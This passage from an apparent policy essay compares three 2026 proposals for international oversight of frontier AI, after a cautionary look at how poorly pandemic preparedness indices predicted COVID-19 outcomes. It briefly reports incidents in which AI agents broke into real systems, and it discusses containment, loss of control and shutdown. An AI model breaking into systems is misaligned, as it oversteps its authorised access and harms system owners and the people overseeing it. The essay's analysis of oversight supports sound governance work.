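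A larger study in *The Lancet* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) covered 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age, the researchers found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and each other more had fewer infections.

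Defenders of the index reply that it measures what a country is able to do, which leaders may fail to act on. That is a fair description, but it also makes a high score weak evidence of protection. They also argue that well-prepared countries recorded a larger share of their deaths, which made their reported figures look worse by comparison.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for this in *BMJ Global Health*. Using estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and adjusting for age, they found that countries with higher index scores had lower mortality. They didn't find this with estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, which relied more on reported deaths. Some of the researchers had also helped to build the index. The question is still open, but preparedness scores clearly didn't predict COVID-19 deaths well enough for anyone to judge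 a country's safety by its rank.

Peer reviewers of AI programmes could easily repeat this mistake by giving a country credit just for having an institute, an audit law and an incident database. They could also run a drill, such as reporting a simulated weakness in a chatbot to the regulator and timing how long the regulator takes to contact the company, check the fix and warn banks. A drill would show whether people use the powers they have on paper, but not how much harm the programme prevents.

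### Three proposals in autumn 2026

A series of incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems increased interest in international oversight during 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing it in June. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI wanted an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed. Political leaders, scientists, and a group of governments and companies made separate proposals between September and November.

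| | September call | October letter | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September | 13 October | 9 November |
| Who signed | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | At least six governments, plus companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral |
| Notable absences | The United States, China, Britain and France (at launch) | Yann LeCun | The United States, China, Google and Meta |
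| What evaluators would examine | Frontier models before release | Whether developers can contain models capable of cyberattacks | Frontier models' potential for misuse and loss of control, and developers' handling of the risks |
| What is missing | Binding force, thresholds and a testing regime | Any power to make developers or governments act | Sanctions, a timetable and shared risk limits |

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the United Nations in September. It calls on companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, but doesn't specify who would make the testing mandatory. The signatories also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation", which country B lacks. They ask UN members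 to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). But Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the call doesn't create a UN agency or specify the thresholds, so governments would have to negotiate both. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that sceptics of AI executives' recent calls for caution ask whether the leading companies want to limit competition. That concern is a reason not to let the companies write the thresholds alone, but it is a weak argument against independent testing.

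The October letter is narrower. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the scientists want an international body to set containment standards, keep a register of serious incidents and eventually make it public. They also want developers to begin by keeping frontier models physically cut off from outside networks, under independent oversight. Evaluators can check a network connection far more easily than a model's inclinations, so containment would be a practical place for countries to start recognising each other's inspections. A public register would also help researchers, who currently have to choose between incident databases with very different totals.

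LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. The scientists partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their letter, which calls the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". But they don't trust companies to fix such lapses voluntarily. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was already enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

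The Paris call is the most useful to a country that wants to reuse foreign results. Its signatories agree to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and create a public repository that could hold test tools and results. They also recognise that the network of state institutes can help make results comparable.

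The wording on access is much weaker. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers commit to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives outsiders very little access could argue that it complies. Developers also promise to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training.

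The list of signatories is uncertain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), so the Dutch list may include participants who hadn't signed. Or they may have signed late, since the declaration stayed open and Canada said it was still updating the list.

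The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the French presidency (Élysée), includes verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. BetaKit adds that nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce it. If OpenAI signed and then refused an evaluator, the other signatories could complain but would have no agreed way to respond.

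### The American objection

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States didn't sign. Earlier, in September, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had proposed a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI. That month, President Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported.

There are serious arguments against a global regulator. It could impose rules on American companies that American voters could not change. If it chose a bad standard, every country would have to follow it, and no country could try something better for the others to copy. Several generations of AI models might also be released before nearly 200 governments finished negotiating.

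But these arguments are mainly about a global regulator with binding powers, which none of the three proposals would create. The September call comes closest because it asks UN members to explore a new institution. Countries can publish results in a common format or recognise each other's laboratories and still make their own laws. The United States already works with nine other members of the international network on how to measure AI. Libnanews reports that after the Paris meeting Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange between countries on risk assessment but stressed that they could monitor models in different ways.

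An opinion piece for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposes a federated network of institutes with common standards for reporting incidents, and compares it to the internet, which has shared technical rules but no central authority. It argues that technical cooperation doesn't have to wait for a political agreement. That seems right for test methods and incident reports, but it is less convincing for access to unreleased models, because many of the most capable ones are American and the US government has shown that it is willing to decide who tests them first.

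Burnham planned to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The G20 normally works by consensus, so any common standard would need the support of both the United States and China.
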